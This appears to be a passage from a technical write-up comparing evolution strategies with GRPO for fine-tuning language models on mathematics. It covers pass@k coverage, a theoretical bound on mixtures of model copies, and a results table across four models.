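Rescued groups are useful for measuring whether training keeps getting a signal, but they do not measure coverage. A method that raises a problem's success rate from 0.05 to 0.06 cuts the share of all-wrong groups of 16 from 44% to 37%. It will therefore rescue more groups than it loses, even if it finds no new kind of solution. Venkatkrishna and colleagues avoid pass@k as a measure of exploration during training, because a model may explore widely and then trade that variety for accuracy. A user who will sample many answers from the final model still needs to know its pass@k.

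### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies also use noisy copies but calculate no gradients. At each step, the program makes N copies of the model with parameters θ, adds random noise ε<sub>i</sub> to copy i, and measures the copy's reward. After standardizing the rewards to z<sub>i</sub>, it updates the model by

$$\theta^{+} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where α sets the step size. The model thus moves towards noise that raised the reward and away from noise that lowered it.

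Ba and colleagues prove that taking one answer from each of several copies is at least as likely to produce a correct answer as taking the same number from a single model with the copies' average success rate. For example, one attempt each from models with success rates of 0 and 0.2 succeeds 20% of the time, compared with 19% for two attempts at a rate of 0.1. But users receive one final model, and the proof guarantees better pass@k for that model only if its success rates stay close to those of a mixture of the copies. The KL divergence between them must be below 2/k<sup>2</sup>, which is 0.002 at k = 32 and 0.00003 at k = 256, so the condition is hardest to meet at large k, where coverage matters most.

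The table compares evolution strategies with GRPO at equal compute. Evolution strategies used 32 noisy copies of the model, and GRPO used groups of eight rollouts. The first three models were trained on GSM8K, and their scores are averages over six varied tests. The last was trained on harder mathematics, and its scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@32 in per cent.

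| Model | Base model | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

Evolution strategies had a higher pass@32 than GRPO on every model, but a lower pass@1. On the 7B model, their pass@1 fell slightly below the base model's. Their gains in pass@32 over the base model were only 0.1 to 1.8 points. Two of the six varied tests are multiple-choice, where 32 random guesses would almost always include the right option. Without those two, the gains on the first three models were 0.4, 1.4 and 0.4 points.

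In the harder setting, the gain of 1.5 points came from solving three more problems out of 600. GRPO solved five fewer problems than the base model but had a higher average over the four benchmarks, because one AIME problem counts far more in that average than one MATH500 problem. Training with evolution strategies for the first half and GRPO for the second gave a pass@1 of 52.3%, close to GRPO's, and the resulting model solved one more problem than the base model with 32 attempts per problem. These results suggest that evolution strategies can preserve coverage at k = 32, but the gains are too small to show that they raise it.

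The method also moved the parameters 41 to 44 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did. Most individual changes were small, and removing many of them hardly affected accuracy on the training task. Distance in parameter space is therefore a poor measure of how much of the base model's ability remains, and anchoring the model's answers works better than anchoring its parameters.
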